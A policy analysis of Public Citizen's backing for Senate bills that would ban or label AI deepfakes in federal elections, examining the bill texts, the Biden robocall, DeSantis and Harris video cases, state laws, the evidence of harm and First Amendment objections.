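# Public Citizen's support for federal bills against deceptive AI in elections

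## Public Citizen and the election deepfake bills it backed

Public Citizen is an American nonprofit that advocates for consumers and works on questions of democratic government through lobbying, lawsuits and research. Ralph Nader, the activist and later Green Party presidential candidate, founded it in 1971, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Public Citizen*. It works on issues including drug safety, energy, trade and money in politics. The group says in *About Us* that it has 1 million members and supporters and takes no government or corporate money. It has one board for a foundation that does research and public education and another for the arm that lobbies and organizes. The Wikipedia article *Public Citizen* lists Robert Weissman and Lisa Gilbert as co-presidents. In 2024 the group urged the Senate to pass three bills on artificial intelligence in elections, all by Amy Klobuchar,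 the Minnesota Democrat who then chaired the Committee on Rules and Administration (the Rules Committee), which handles election bills. One would ban certain AI fakes of federal candidates, another would require labels on political ads made with AI, and the third would give election offices advice.

A deepfake here is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. In Common Dreams' *Public Citizen Rolls Out New Tracker of State-Level Bills* (2023), Public Citizen defines a political deepfake more narrowly, as a fake of a candidate that is meant to damage the candidate's reputation and deceive voters.

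Federal law had no rule about election deepfakes in 2023. The governing statute is the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces through civil proceedings. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023) identified two relevant provisions. One bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting another candidate or party in a damaging way, and bars anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. The other requires many political ads to state who paid for them, but not whether AI made them. A group with no tie to a campaign could therefore run a fake of a candidate, include the usual statement of who paid, and break neither rule. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) reports that the FEC confirmed in September 2024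 that the misrepresentation provision covers AI-made material, but issued no new rules. Federal law still did not regulate these ads in June 2026, according to the law-firm alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

The FEC also treats paid and unpaid online speech differently. Under its rule on public communications in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an internet message counts as public political advertising only if someone pays to place or promote it on another person's site, app or platform. The agency explained in the Federal Register's *Internet Communications* (2006) that most people can afford to speak online, whereas broadcasting to the public is expensive, and that the expense of a paid online ad sets it apart from ordinary internet use.

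### The ban bill

Klobuchar introduced the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (S. 2770) in the U.S. Senate on September 12, 2023. Her cosponsors were the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and the Democrats Chris Coons and Michael Bennet. The Rules Committee replaced the whole text with a substitute, which it reported on May 15, 2024. The account below follows that version.

Material must meet two requirements to count as "deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media". First, AI must have altered an existing image, recording or video, or generated a new one, so that the result "appears authentic". Second, the material must mislead a "reasonable person" who takes into account its quality and the channel that carries it. That person would either get a fundamentally different impression of what someone said or did than the unaltered original would give, or believe that the material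 accurately shows speech or conduct that never took place. The second alternative covers fakes that have no original. Because the channel counts, the definition could cover a clip played in a phone call but not the same clip posted on a comedian's page.

Under the prohibition, no "person, political committee, or other entity" may "knowingly distribute" such media of a candidate for federal office to influence an election or solicit funds. The ban bill does not specify whether "knowingly" also requires the distributor to know that the clip is fake. Somebody who forwards a convincing fake in good faith would have a decent argument that this is not a knowing violation, but would have to make that argument to a judge. A smaller ambiguity is that the prohibition covers "materially deceptive" media, while the definition is of "deceptive" media and "materially" is undefined.

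The purpose requirement can be met without malice. The wording would cover a campaign's fake but flattering scene of its own candidate wading into a flood, as well as an opponent's smear. Public Citizen (2024) summarized the bill as a prohibition on "intentionally deceptive deepfakes in election advertising", which is narrower than the text. The bill is not limited to advertising and does not explicitly require intent to deceive.

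The bill also covers fakes distributed "in carrying out a Federal election activity", a term from existing law, even if the person in the fake is not a candidate. The FEC's *Definition of Federal Election Activity (FEA)* describes the relevant type as a public communication that refers to a clearly identified federal candidate and promotes, supports, attacks or opposes a candidate for that office, at any time of year. An example would be a television ad attacking a senator with a faked confession by the senator's aide. Online, this provision would apply only to paid messages because of the FEC's definition of a public communication, but the bill covers fakes of the candidates themselves even in unpaid posts.

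There are three exceptions. A broadcaster or streaming service may show a fake in a genuine newscast, interview or documentary if it makes clear that the fake's authenticity is in question. A newspaper, magazine or online publication that regularly carries news may publish one if it states that the material does not accurately represent the candidate. Satire and parody are exempt and need no label, but the bill does not define either term.

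Enforcement rests mainly with the candidate whose voice or likeness appears in the fake, or who is its subject. The candidate may ask a court to stop the distribution, in an action that takes precedence over other cases, and may seek damages. The court may award legal fees to whichever side wins, so a candidate who loses may have to pay the other side's. The candidate must prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Voters who were fooled and non-candidates whose faces appear in the fake get no right to sue.

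The FEC would probably have a role as well. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Federal Election Campaign Act's existing civil and criminal penalties would apply to any new AI provision unless Congress provided otherwise, and the ban bill does not. The criminal penalties, though, apply to violations involving at least $2,000 in contributions or spending in a year, so they are a poor fit for a free post. The bill also does not require online platforms to take down deceptive content, although Klobuchar told the Senate in July 2024, according to the Congressional Record (2024), that technology companies wanted to be able to point to a law under which "we have to take it down". A candidate would first have to win a court order.

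Most of the committee's changes were small. The substitute bars distribution "for the purpose of" influencing an election where the original had "with the intent to", and it rewords the description of AI (introducing "natural learning processing", apparently a slip for natural language processing). More significantly, it drops a provision that made any violation "defamation per se", a category in which the law presumes harm to reputation, so the plaintiff does not have to prove it. A candidate could still sue for defamation, but the bill would no longer provide that presumption.

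### The disclaimer bill, its forerunner and the guidance bill

In May 2023, before the proposed ban, Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a labeling bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023). Klobuchar followed thirteen days later with the U.S. Senate's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023), joined by Cory Booker and Bennet. The act would have required a statement on political ads containing any image or video footage that generative AI had produced "in whole or in part". It would also have extended the legal category of ads that mention a candidate shortly before an election to include paid ads on large online platforms. The labeling rule was too broad because it had no exemption for trivial edits, so an AI-retouched sky would have needed a label. It was also too narrow because it covered only images and video, so a cloned voice played over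 genuine footage would not have needed one.

Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 3875, in March 2024 with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski. The bill fixed both faults. It adds audio, and it applies to material "substantially generated by artificial intelligence", meaning that generative AI created or materially altered it. An item is exempt from the label only if AI's alterations were minor, such as color editing, cropping or resizing, and the result does not give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding. *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, joins the two conditions with "or", but the bill uses "and". So an AI-generated picture of a wheat field that misleads nobody would still need a label, because AI did more than alter it slightly.

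The bill covers communications by broadcast, print, billboard, mail, telephone bank, "internet or other digital medium" or other public political advertising, if they do one of the following:

- expressly advocate for or against a candidate's nomination or election;
- refer to a candidate between 120 days before a primary, caucus or nominating convention and the day of the general election;
- ask for contributions to a candidate, a political committee or anyone else who pays for such ads.

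Only the middle category has a time window. Using a candidate's voice or likeness counts as referring to the candidate, so the rule still applies if an ad leaves out the name.

The committee's substitute limited the bill to paid communications. In the March version, the duty arose whenever a covered communication contained AI material, but in the May version it arises when "a person makes a disbursement for the purpose of financing" such a communication. "Financing" could mean more than buying ad space. A person who pays a studio to produce a fake and then posts it for free has arguably financed it. The FEC would have to settle the point, either case by case or in the regulations that the bill requires it to write within 90 days.

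The bill describes forms of label that are certain to comply, without ruling out others. To be certain of complying, an image needs a permanently attached notice in letters that are as large as most of the other text or otherwise meet existing size rules. Audio needs a voice at the beginning or end stating, for at least four seconds, that the named payer "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication". A video with sound needs both the spoken notice and a written one that stays on screen throughout.

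The FEC would enforce the disclaimer bill, which directs the agency to draw up a schedule of fines of up to $50,000 per communication, based on earlier violations and how widely the communication spread. Anyone who failed to answer an FEC notice in time would be treated as admitting the facts alleged in the complaint. Complainants could go to court over the agency's inaction after 45 days instead of 120. The label requirement would take effect immediately, even if the regulations weren't ready. That was a sensible precaution, since the FEC needs four votes out of six to adopt a rule and had already deadlocked once over AI.

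The U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024), or S. 3897, would give the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports state and local election offices, 60 days to issue voluntary guidelines in consultation with the government's standards institute. The guidelines would cover the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections, cybersecurity, and AI's effects on accurate election information and on disinformation. The bill would not regulate speech. An amendment by Senator Laphonza Butler added a study of how people used AI in the 2024 elections, according to NACo's *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation* (2024).

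### Banning and labelling compared

| | Ban bill | Disclaimer bill |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No distribution | Distribution with a label |
| Who must comply | Anyone who knowingly distributes the fake | Whoever pays for the communication |
| Material | Realistic AI fakes that would mislead a reasonable person | AI images, audio or video beyond minor edits, misleading or not |
| Paid or unpaid | Both, for fakes of a candidate | Paid only |
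| Time of year | Always | Always for express advocacy and fundraising; otherwise from 120 days before a primary, caucus or convention to the general election |
| Parody | Exempt | Label required |
| Enforcement | The candidate, in court; probably also the FEC | The FEC |
| Money at stake | Damages, with no stated cap | Fines up to $50,000 per communication |

The two bills overlap, but each covers material the other does not. A harmless AI-generated wheat field in a paid ad needs a label and raises no issue under the ban, while a vicious fake that a volunteer posts for free may violate the ban without needing a label. Labelling a fake does not automatically make it legal, because the ban bill has no exception for labelled material. A label might still help indirectly, because the reasonable-person test depends on whether viewers would believe what the video shows, and they are less likely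 to believe it if "created by artificial intelligence" is on the screen for thirty seconds.

### Three cases

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to "save your vote for the November election". The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the federal telecommunications regulator, traces the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer wrote the script, had an acquaintance produce the recording for $150, and hired a robocall firm that placed 9,581 calls. The FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for the fake voice. A state jury later acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). The defense had argued that the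 message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate in that primary.

Both federal bills fit these facts better than the state charges did. Biden was seeking re-election, and the ban bill protects any candidate for federal office, whether or not the candidate is on a particular state's ballot. Kramer's best defense would probably have concerned purpose. At trial, Kramer claimed to have been trying to warn people about AI, not sway the primary. Biden would have had to overcome that claim by clear and convincing evidence, though the wording of the message would have helped him. An injunction would have come too late, since Kramer had ordered the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. and the firm had placed all of them by 7:12, so damages would have been the only remedy left.

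The disclaimer bill covers telephone banks, treats a candidate's voice as a reference to the candidate, and was written for paid messages like this one. The call fell within the 120 days, so Kramer would have had to include a spoken notice or face a fine. The $50,000 cap probably applies to the whole message, not to each call, because the bill bases the fine partly on how widely the message was distributed. The cap is under 1% of the fine the FCC imposed. Someone who uses another person's phone number also seems unlikely to add an honest label, so in a case like this the bill would have done more to punish the caller than to warn voters.

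In June 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video on Twitter that criticized Donald Trump and included fake images of him embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who had become a target for many Republicans over COVID-19. The images appeared in a collage of six pictures, three apparently AI-generated and three real, according to Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023). NDTV's *Is Trump Kissing Top US Scientist Dr Anthony Fauci?* reports that the video did not disclose any use of AI. When Trump's allies complained about fake campaign ads, a person familiar with the DeSantis operation replied, "This was not an ad, it was a social media post."

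That reply would be no defense under the ban bill, because the ban covers unpaid fakes of a candidate. DeSantis's lawyers would have had a better argument that a reasonable person would have noticed the blurred hair and the nonsense lettering in the background. Mixing in real photographs weakens that argument. In the NPR story that Michigan Public republished, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, said the real photographs may have made the others more believable.

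The reply might well have worked under the disclaimer bill, since an unpaid tweet needs no label unless the campaign's production costs count as a disbursement. A video that merely criticized Trump, without urging a vote or asking for money, would also have been too early to need one. The first Republican contest was the Iowa caucuses of January 15, 2024, so the 120-day window would have opened in mid-September 2023, more than three months after the video appeared. The window leaves out many of the early attacks that are a normal part of a presidential primary.

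The Harris video is the hardest of the three, and Klobuchar used it to argue for the disclaimer bill. Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, posted it on July 26, 2024, according to ABC10. It reworked one of Kamala Harris's campaign ads, using an AI clone of her voice to call her a "diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X with only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, and his post drew 130 million views, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Just Shared a Parody Ad With AI-Generated Clone* (2024). Two days later, Musk clarified that the video was satire.

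Two people who follow deepfakes closely disagreed about whether the video would fool people. Farid thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, while Weissman, of Public Citizen, told the Associated Press that "most people will believe it to be real". Under the ban bill's reasonable-person test, a judge would have had to decide between these views. But if the video counts as parody, it is exempt however many people it deceives, and nothing in the text removes the exemption when somebody reposts the clip without its label. Klobuchar, the ban's chief sponsor, accepted that the video was a parody outside the ban, although Weissman called it "the kind of thing that we've been warning about".

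Klobuchar responded by pointing to the other bill. According to the Congressional Record, she told the Senate on July 31, 2024, that a label would "especially help in cases of parody" and cited Musk's post as an example. The post meets nearly every condition for requiring a label. It was on the internet, it used a candidate's voice, it fell within the window, and the AI alteration was far from minor. The missing condition is payment. Nothing in KQED's account suggests that Musk paid to produce or promote the video, and sharing a post on X is free. The March version might have covered the post because its operative sentence had no payment condition, although even that draft assumed that someone had paid, since its spoken notice had to name the payer. But Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the bill with the committee's substitute, under which Musk would almost certainly have owed no label.

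The labeling requirement could have reached Musk's post only indirectly, through Kohls. If Kohls had spent money on making the video, and the FEC treated that as financing it, he would have had to label it. A written notice running the length of the video would then have stayed in the file when Musk posted it, unlike the word "parody", which was only in Kohls's caption. That depends on a generous reading of "disbursement" and on the creator complying. To cover Musk directly, the Senate would have had to require labels on unpaid posts, which would have included the ordinary online speech that the FEC chose not to regulate in 2006.

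## How Public Citizen supported the bills and the case it made

Public Citizen was campaigning against election deepfakes before Klobuchar introduced the ban bill. In May 2023, it asked the presidential candidates and both parties to pledge not to use them. In July it petitioned the FEC for a rule, which the agency declined to write, as The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) reports. There is no clear record that Public Citizen endorsed the REAL Political Advertisements Act, the labeling bill of May 2023. Its support for the later bills is better documented and came mostly through press statements, written submissions and one joint letter.

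### Statements, letters and endorsements

The Rules Committee held a hearing on AI and elections on September 27, 2023, two weeks after Klobuchar introduced the ban bill. Five people testified. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, Trevor Potter of the Campaign Legal Center and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights favored new rules to varying degrees, while Neil Chilson and Ari Cohn were more skeptical. Public Citizen did not testify but sent a short written statement, which the committee printed in the hearing record (Senate Rules Committee, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023, pp. 106–107). A week before the hearing, Weissman (2023) had listed the dangers Public Citizen saw in a set of slides, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Threats to Democracy*. They included a fake released too late in the campaign for anyone to disprove it, and the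 "deniability of authentic content".

In October 2023, Public Citizen endorsed the AI Labeling Act, a bill by Democrat Brian Schatz and Republican John Kennedy that covered AI content in general. Richard Anthony, a Public Citizen advocate, mentioned deepfakes of political leaders alongside fake celebrity endorsements and phone scams that use a relative's cloned voice in the group's *Bipartisan Bill Is “Crucial Guardrail” Against Dangerous Misuses of Generative AI*. The endorsement shows that Public Citizen favored labels, but it did not extend to the disclaimer bill, which did not exist until March 2024. The group also endorsed a later version of the act, which would require both visible and machine-readable disclosures, according to *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content* from Senator John Curtis's office.

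When the Rules Committee met in May 2024 to vote on Klobuchar's three bills, Weissman worried that they would go no further. In Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, he wrote that this "must not be a theatrical vote" and called for legislation to reach President Biden quickly.

The group's clearest endorsement of all three bills came on June 27, 2024, in a joint letter to the Senate's leaders, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. Verified Voting (2024), an election-security organization that signed it, published the full text. The 53 signatories asked for a "quick floor vote" so that safeguards would be in place that fall "if possible". They included the AFL-CIO, the NAACP, the League of Women Voters, Common Cause, several religious groups, and Potter's and Wiley's organizations. No prominent conservative organization signed, which probably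 limited the letter's influence on McConnell, even though all three bills had come out of committee labeled "bipartisan".

The signatories described the bills imprecisely. They did not mention that the ban bill covers unpaid posts or that the disclaimer bill's duties apply year-round, and at one point they credited the bills to the Judiciary Committee.

Public Citizen's next appeal, *Senate Must Immediately Pass Sen. Klobuchar’s AI and Elections Bills*, is undated but announced a Senate vote "today." It is probably from July 31, 2024, when Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the ban bill and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent. The request failed because a single objection is enough to block it. Lisa Gilbert, the group's co-president, wrote in the appeal that deepfakes had already targeted Harris and Trump, whereas the June letter had named Biden and Trump. That change fits a date just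 after the Harris video. September 24 is also possible, since Klobuchar spoke for the bills again that day, according to the Congressional Record.

Public Citizen gave the ban bill less prominence when it addressed Congress in 2025. J.B. Branch, its technology accountability advocate, submitted a statement for a hearing on deepfakes by the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Klobuchar was the subcommittee's senior Democrat and had reintroduced the ban bill that March, but Branch did not mention it. Public Citizen asked for clear labels on all AI-generated content and watermarks that would help investigators trace it. It also asked that federal law not override state laws. Branch offered the subcommittee the model legislation the group had drafted for state legislatures. Elections were now one concern among several, after deepfake pornography and alongside scams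 and the cloning of artists' voices.

In 2026 Public Citizen also supported other bills with similar aims. The AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced in July, would extend the existing rule against fraudulent misrepresentation to AI content and drop the requirement that the misrepresentation be damaging. Craig Holman of Public Citizen said in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026) that it was "well past time" for Congress to act. The group also endorsed the FAIR Elections Act, described in the Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*. That bill would prohibit knowingly spreading AI-made falsehoods about when, where or how to vote in order to stop someone from voting, and would ban deepfakes of election workers. Klobuchar's ban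 bill mostly omits these provisions.

### Labels in Maine, criminal penalties in Texas

Public Citizen has supported quite different kinds of law in the states. Public Citizen (2025) backed an amendment to a Maine bill, LD 517, that would require disclosure and prohibit nothing. The testimony is dated January 22, 2025, but is probably from January 2026, since the bill became law in March 2026. Holman, who wrote it, called the proposal "a transparency measure and not a restriction on the content of speech". The proposal was narrower than the federal disclaimer bill because it covered only deceptive AI content intended to harm a candidate or party or to mislead voters, and it exempted satire. Such a rule would probably not have required a label on the Harris video, Klobuchar's main example.

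In 2025, Shelley's *Public Citizen Testimony in Support of SB 893* asked Texas state senators to extend the state's existing criminal ban, which applied only to deepfake videos and only within 30 days of an election. The bill would have added images and removed the time limit, which Shelley called arbitrary because a fake can do damage earlier. Making a deepfake video would have remained a Class A misdemeanor, and making an image would have become a lesser Class B misdemeanor. But prosecutors would have had to show an intent to deceive and cause injury, and a clear label on an image would have been a defense. The bill failed that June.

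Shelley particularly liked the intent requirement because it meant that "only malicious actors will be punished". The federal ban bill has neither that requirement nor a defense for labelled material, and Public Citizen asked for neither in its 2024 letter and press statements. A reasonable explanation is that a criminal conviction is a harsher sanction than an injunction or damages. But Shelley's reasoning also gives some support to the view that the federal bill was too broad.

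The group has kept a public tracker of such laws since November 2023, when five states had one. Public Citizen counted Montana as the 25th state in 2025 (*25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*) and Maryland as the 30th in 2026 (*30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*). By June 15, 2026, its *Tracker* listed enacted laws in 33 states, but a court had struck down Hawaii's law and the one in Massachusetts had expired in February 2025, leaving 31. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists 31 states, but it includes some laws that courts have put on hold, so the two lists may differ.

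Public Citizen has used these totals to make two requests of Congress. In 2024 it cited the states' progress as a reason for Congress to pass its own law, and from 2025 also as a reason not to override the states. The requests are compatible if a federal law sets a minimum and lets states go further, as Branch proposed. The tracker shows that the idea appeals to legislators of both parties, but it does not show whether the laws deter anyone, and it counts a ban and a labeling rule equally. Support has not been universal. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in 2024, two years before the state enacted one, and Virginia's governor vetoed two in 2025.

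### The argument and the evidence for it

Public Citizen's case for a federal law changed little between 2023 and 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Voters cannot recognize a good fake.
2. A fake could therefore swing a close race, and the existence of fakes lets candidates deny authentic recordings. Both would deepen voters' alienation.
3. State laws leave federal elections exposed.
4. Congress should therefore act before the next election.

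Public Citizen explained the first premise most fully in its comment to the FEC. It accepted that campaigns had always exaggerated, but argued that motivated voters and journalists could once separate fact from fiction quickly, and that AI was changing this. In May 2023 it had described the problem partly as a future one, predicting that the average person would find detection harder as the technology improved. By 2026 Weissman was saying that voters had "no realistic way" to tell.

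Weissman was responding to a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, that Senate Republicans had posted. The video had a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. In Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, Weissman called the watermark "all but invisible" and more like an admission of wrongdoing than an attempt at transparency. This is good evidence that a labeling rule needs to specify size and duration, as the disclaimer bill's model labels do. It is weaker evidence that voters would be fooled, because Weissman based that judgment on watching the video, not on testing it on voters. The failed Texas bill would have made a clear label a defense for images. If Texas had applied the same approach to videos, a court would have had to decide how visible a watermark must be.

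Most of Public Citizen's evidence on detection consists of examples like this. The Maine testimony cites news reports about the fake Trump and Fauci images and about a cloned voice of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago in 2023, appearing to condone police brutality. The June 2024 letter links to news stories about the fakes of Biden and Trump. These examples show that people make political deepfakes, but not how many viewers believe them. Audience figures don't measure belief either. Klobuchar told the 2023 hearing that nearly 200,000 users had seen a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren within a week, which is only an upper limit on how many of them it fooled.

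Public Citizen's examples do not establish its premise that voters cannot tell real from fake, which is a claim about nearly all voters and nearly all good fakes. The premise was probably too strong for the Trump and Fauci images, which had visible errors, though better tools have presumably made it more plausible since. A proper test would show people real and fake clips, ideally with the captions and account names they would see online, and count the mistakes. Without one, even experts have little evidence to judge by, as the disagreement between Farid and Weissman over the Harris video showed.

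Even a fake that everyone believes may not change many votes. In the Maine testimony, Holman follows the Vallas example with "Vallas lost the race," which implies that the fake contributed to his defeat. That is hard to support, because the news report Holman cites is from February 27, 2023, and Vallas came first in the next day's vote before losing the runoff in April. Shelley's example, fake audio of a party leader in Slovakia that circulated two days before an election, is closer to the scenario Public Citizen fears most. Shelley called the recording damaging but did not present evidence that it changed the result.

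*Don't Panic Yet*, a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives reasons to doubt that such effects are large. Persuading large numbers of people is difficult, campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want, and AI has done little to make narrowly targeted messages more effective. Social, economic and personal circumstances influence votes more than AI-generated content does. The review describes the alarm as part of a recurring cycle of panics about new technology, and warns that this alarm distracts from problems such as voter disenfranchisement.

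These are reasons to expect small effects on average, but Public Citizen's argument does not depend on a large average effect. If a few hundred votes separate two candidates, a fake that moves one voter in a thousand may be enough to change the result. The claim is difficult to confirm or refute, because so small an effect would be hard to separate from everything else that happened in the last week of a campaign. A law might still be worth having as insurance. But a court order would probably come too late, as with the Biden robocalls, so the ban bill would have to work mainly by deterring people.

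People could also deny that real recordings are genuine, a subtler problem that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Simon said at the 2023 hearing that once people know convincing fakes exist, they may dismiss a genuine video that contradicts what they already believe. Public Citizen made the same point in its slides and in the joint letter, though the letter includes no example of a candidate denying a real recording. It is also unclear how much the bills would help, since neither would stop a politician from calling an authentic recording fake. If voters came to expect labels on fakes, the excuse might become less convincing, but an unlabelled fake would then look more genuine.

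The claim about alienation is the hardest to test. Holman argued in Maine that voters who cannot tell fact from fiction will increasingly doubt the value of voting. Public Citizen told Oregon legislators in 2024 that 80% of voters in a Data for Progress survey were concerned about deepfakes of candidates. But that figure measures concern about deepfakes, not whether they reduce trust. Repeated warnings that no recording is reliable could also cause some of the same distrust.

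The groups wrote in June 2024 that state action left federal elections "unprotected", which is largely right but overstated. New Hampshire had charged Kramer under its own laws, and although his acquittal is an argument for a clearer law, it doesn't prove that states had no role. Even states that had acted left gaps. Texas banned election deepfakes in 2019 but kept its 30-day limit when SB 893 failed, which means the ban would not cover much of the Talarico campaign.

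Public Citizen pushed back its deadline for new rules as Congress missed it. In its June 2024 letter, the group asked for rules to be in place that fall if possible. In its later appeal to the Senate, it asked for them "for future federal elections", and by May 2026 it was citing the midterms as the deadline.

### Whether the harm was speculative

The critics' main factual objection was that there was little harm to prevent. On the day of the committee vote in May 2024, James Czerniawski and Scott Blackburn of Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called the three bills "a classic case of a solution in search of a problem". By contrast, in Public Citizen's *New FCC Action on AI Meets the Moment*, published the same year, Weissman said it was "virtually certain" that a wave of deepfakes would deceive voters, swing elections and cause chaos in 2024 if the authorities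 failed to act.

Neither prediction has held up very well. The critics were wrong if they meant that nobody was making deceptive deepfakes. The Biden robocalls had gone out four months before they wrote, the Harris video followed in July, and a national party's Senate campaigners were behind the Talarico video in 2026. Weissman was right that fakes would appear. His forecast depended on federal authorities adopting no new election rules, and they adopted none, but there is no good evidence that deepfakes swung the 2024 election.

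Public Citizen's own research is more cautious than its press statements. In *The Nature and Risks of AI-Generated Deepfakes in Political Communications*, Holman (2025) used a database of political deepfake incidents to examine misinformation, election outcomes and trust. Holman describes 2024 as the first serious onslaught of realistic campaign deepfakes, but the main conclusion is that there will be a "likely significant impact" on later elections. A database of incidents can show who makes deepfakes and what they depict, but it cannot show on its own how many votes they changed, because that requires a comparison with how people would have voted without them.

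In December 2025, Branch (2025), in *From Principles to Policy*, told a House committee that AI's harms were "no longer speculative", and listed deepfake election interference first, ahead of harms including fraud and child sexual abuse material. Branch supported the election example with an article about the global governance of deepfakes, not a measurement of their effect on voters. Claims about 2026 also lack measurements. Schiff said in July that fraudulent AI advertising had "proliferated in races across the country", but the announcement gives no count of ads or estimate of spending.

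Holman of Public Citizen also told Maine's legislators that voters have a right to know when someone is deceiving them, whether or not the deception changes the result. A candidate whose cloned voice says something vile has a complaint even after winning by twenty points, much as a customer can complain about a fraudulent advertisement for a product that few people bought. This argument is a better basis for the bills than the prediction that deepfakes will decide elections. It supports a labeling rule more easily than a ban, because a label informs voters without removing the speech. The case for a ban also has to claim that informing voters is not enough.

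## Whether a ban or a label would violate the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects much false speech, including lies about politics. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military honors and ruled that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The justices in the majority disagreed on how strong a justification a law against lying needs. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told The Washington Times (2024) that some lower courts have struck down bans on campaign lies, but added, "Maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake."

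The exceptions for speech such as defamation and fraud are narrow and usually require proof of harm. Outside them, a law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. The ban bill would almost certainly face this test, because it applies only to clips that show certain people and misrepresent them.

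### The case against the ban bill

On May 14, 2024, the day before the Rules Committee voted, six organizations wrote to Klobuchar and Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, to oppose the ban bill. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy group, published the letter. The other signatories were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the California Policy Center. They argued that the bill would impose a prior restraint, address an unproven problem, restrict too much speech and overlook a less restrictive remedy.

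A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts presume it unconstitutional. The claim that the bill is a prior restraint is the groups' weakest argument against the bill as a whole, since courts don't usually treat the threat of later damages as a prior restraint. The argument is stronger against the candidate's right to seek an injunction, especially one granted before a full trial. The candidate must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, which offers some protection, but it is less clear how that requirement would work for an emergency order in the last days of a campaign.

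The groups argued that to show a restriction is needed, Congress must identify "an actual problem in need of solving" and show that the speech directly causes it. They cited research finding that deepfakes are not significantly more persuasive than other fakes, and court rulings that common sense is not enough to prove a ban on election lies is necessary. Public Citizen's collection of examples might well fall short of that standard.

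The objection that the bill restricts too much speech is harder to answer, partly because of a case involving Bo Hines, a congressional candidate in North Carolina. In May 2022, Hines demanded that several media outlets stop airing an opponent's ad that contained a deepfake of him saying, "I'm a lot more liberal on certain social issues." The quotation was real and came from a 2017 article, but the video of him saying it was fake.

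TechFreedom and the other groups wrote that the bill would prohibit this ad, and they are probably right. The ad showed a federal candidate, aimed to influence an election and used AI to produce something that looked authentic. If the opponent altered existing footage, viewers would get a fundamentally different impression of what Hines said in that footage. If the opponent generated the whole video, it is less certain that the bill would apply. Hines did say the words, though not on camera, so the opponent could argue that the speech was real. Hines could reply that the scene in the video never happened. A judge might also decide that an accurate quotation isn't "materially" deceptive. The knowledge requirement would do little for an opponent who knew the video was synthetic, and the parody and news exceptions would not cover an ordinary attack ad.

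In *Statement of Trevor Potter*, Potter (2023) argued for regulation by citing a similar case, in which a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) used AI to read a candidate's social media post in an imitation of his voice. He objected that listeners could reasonably have believed they were hearing the candidate. This is a real deception, because a voice conveys a tone that the written post may not have had, and a new video can make an old quotation seem current. A caption such as "AI video, quotation from 2017" would correct most of the deception, but it might not make the ad legal under the ban bill.

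The bill would not cover some very misleading edits because they were made without AI. The groups pointed to a 2020 Biden campaign video that cut more than a dozen sentences from a Trump speech to make it appear that Trump had called COVID-19 a "hoax". They also cited a video in which Biden appeared to agree to defund police departments. Critics accused Representative Steve Scalise of editing it deceptively. Potter acknowledged that political ads can distort reality without AI, but argued that AI makes realistic fakes much easier to create. That is a sensible reason for Congress to start with AI, but under strict scrutiny a judge may ask why a law against deception ignores equally deceptive speech.

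The groups also objected that the bill treats a message between friends like a mass campaign, and that it applies as soon as someone announces a candidacy. The knowledge requirement would at most protect people who don't know that a clip is fake, and no provision addresses the objection about timing.

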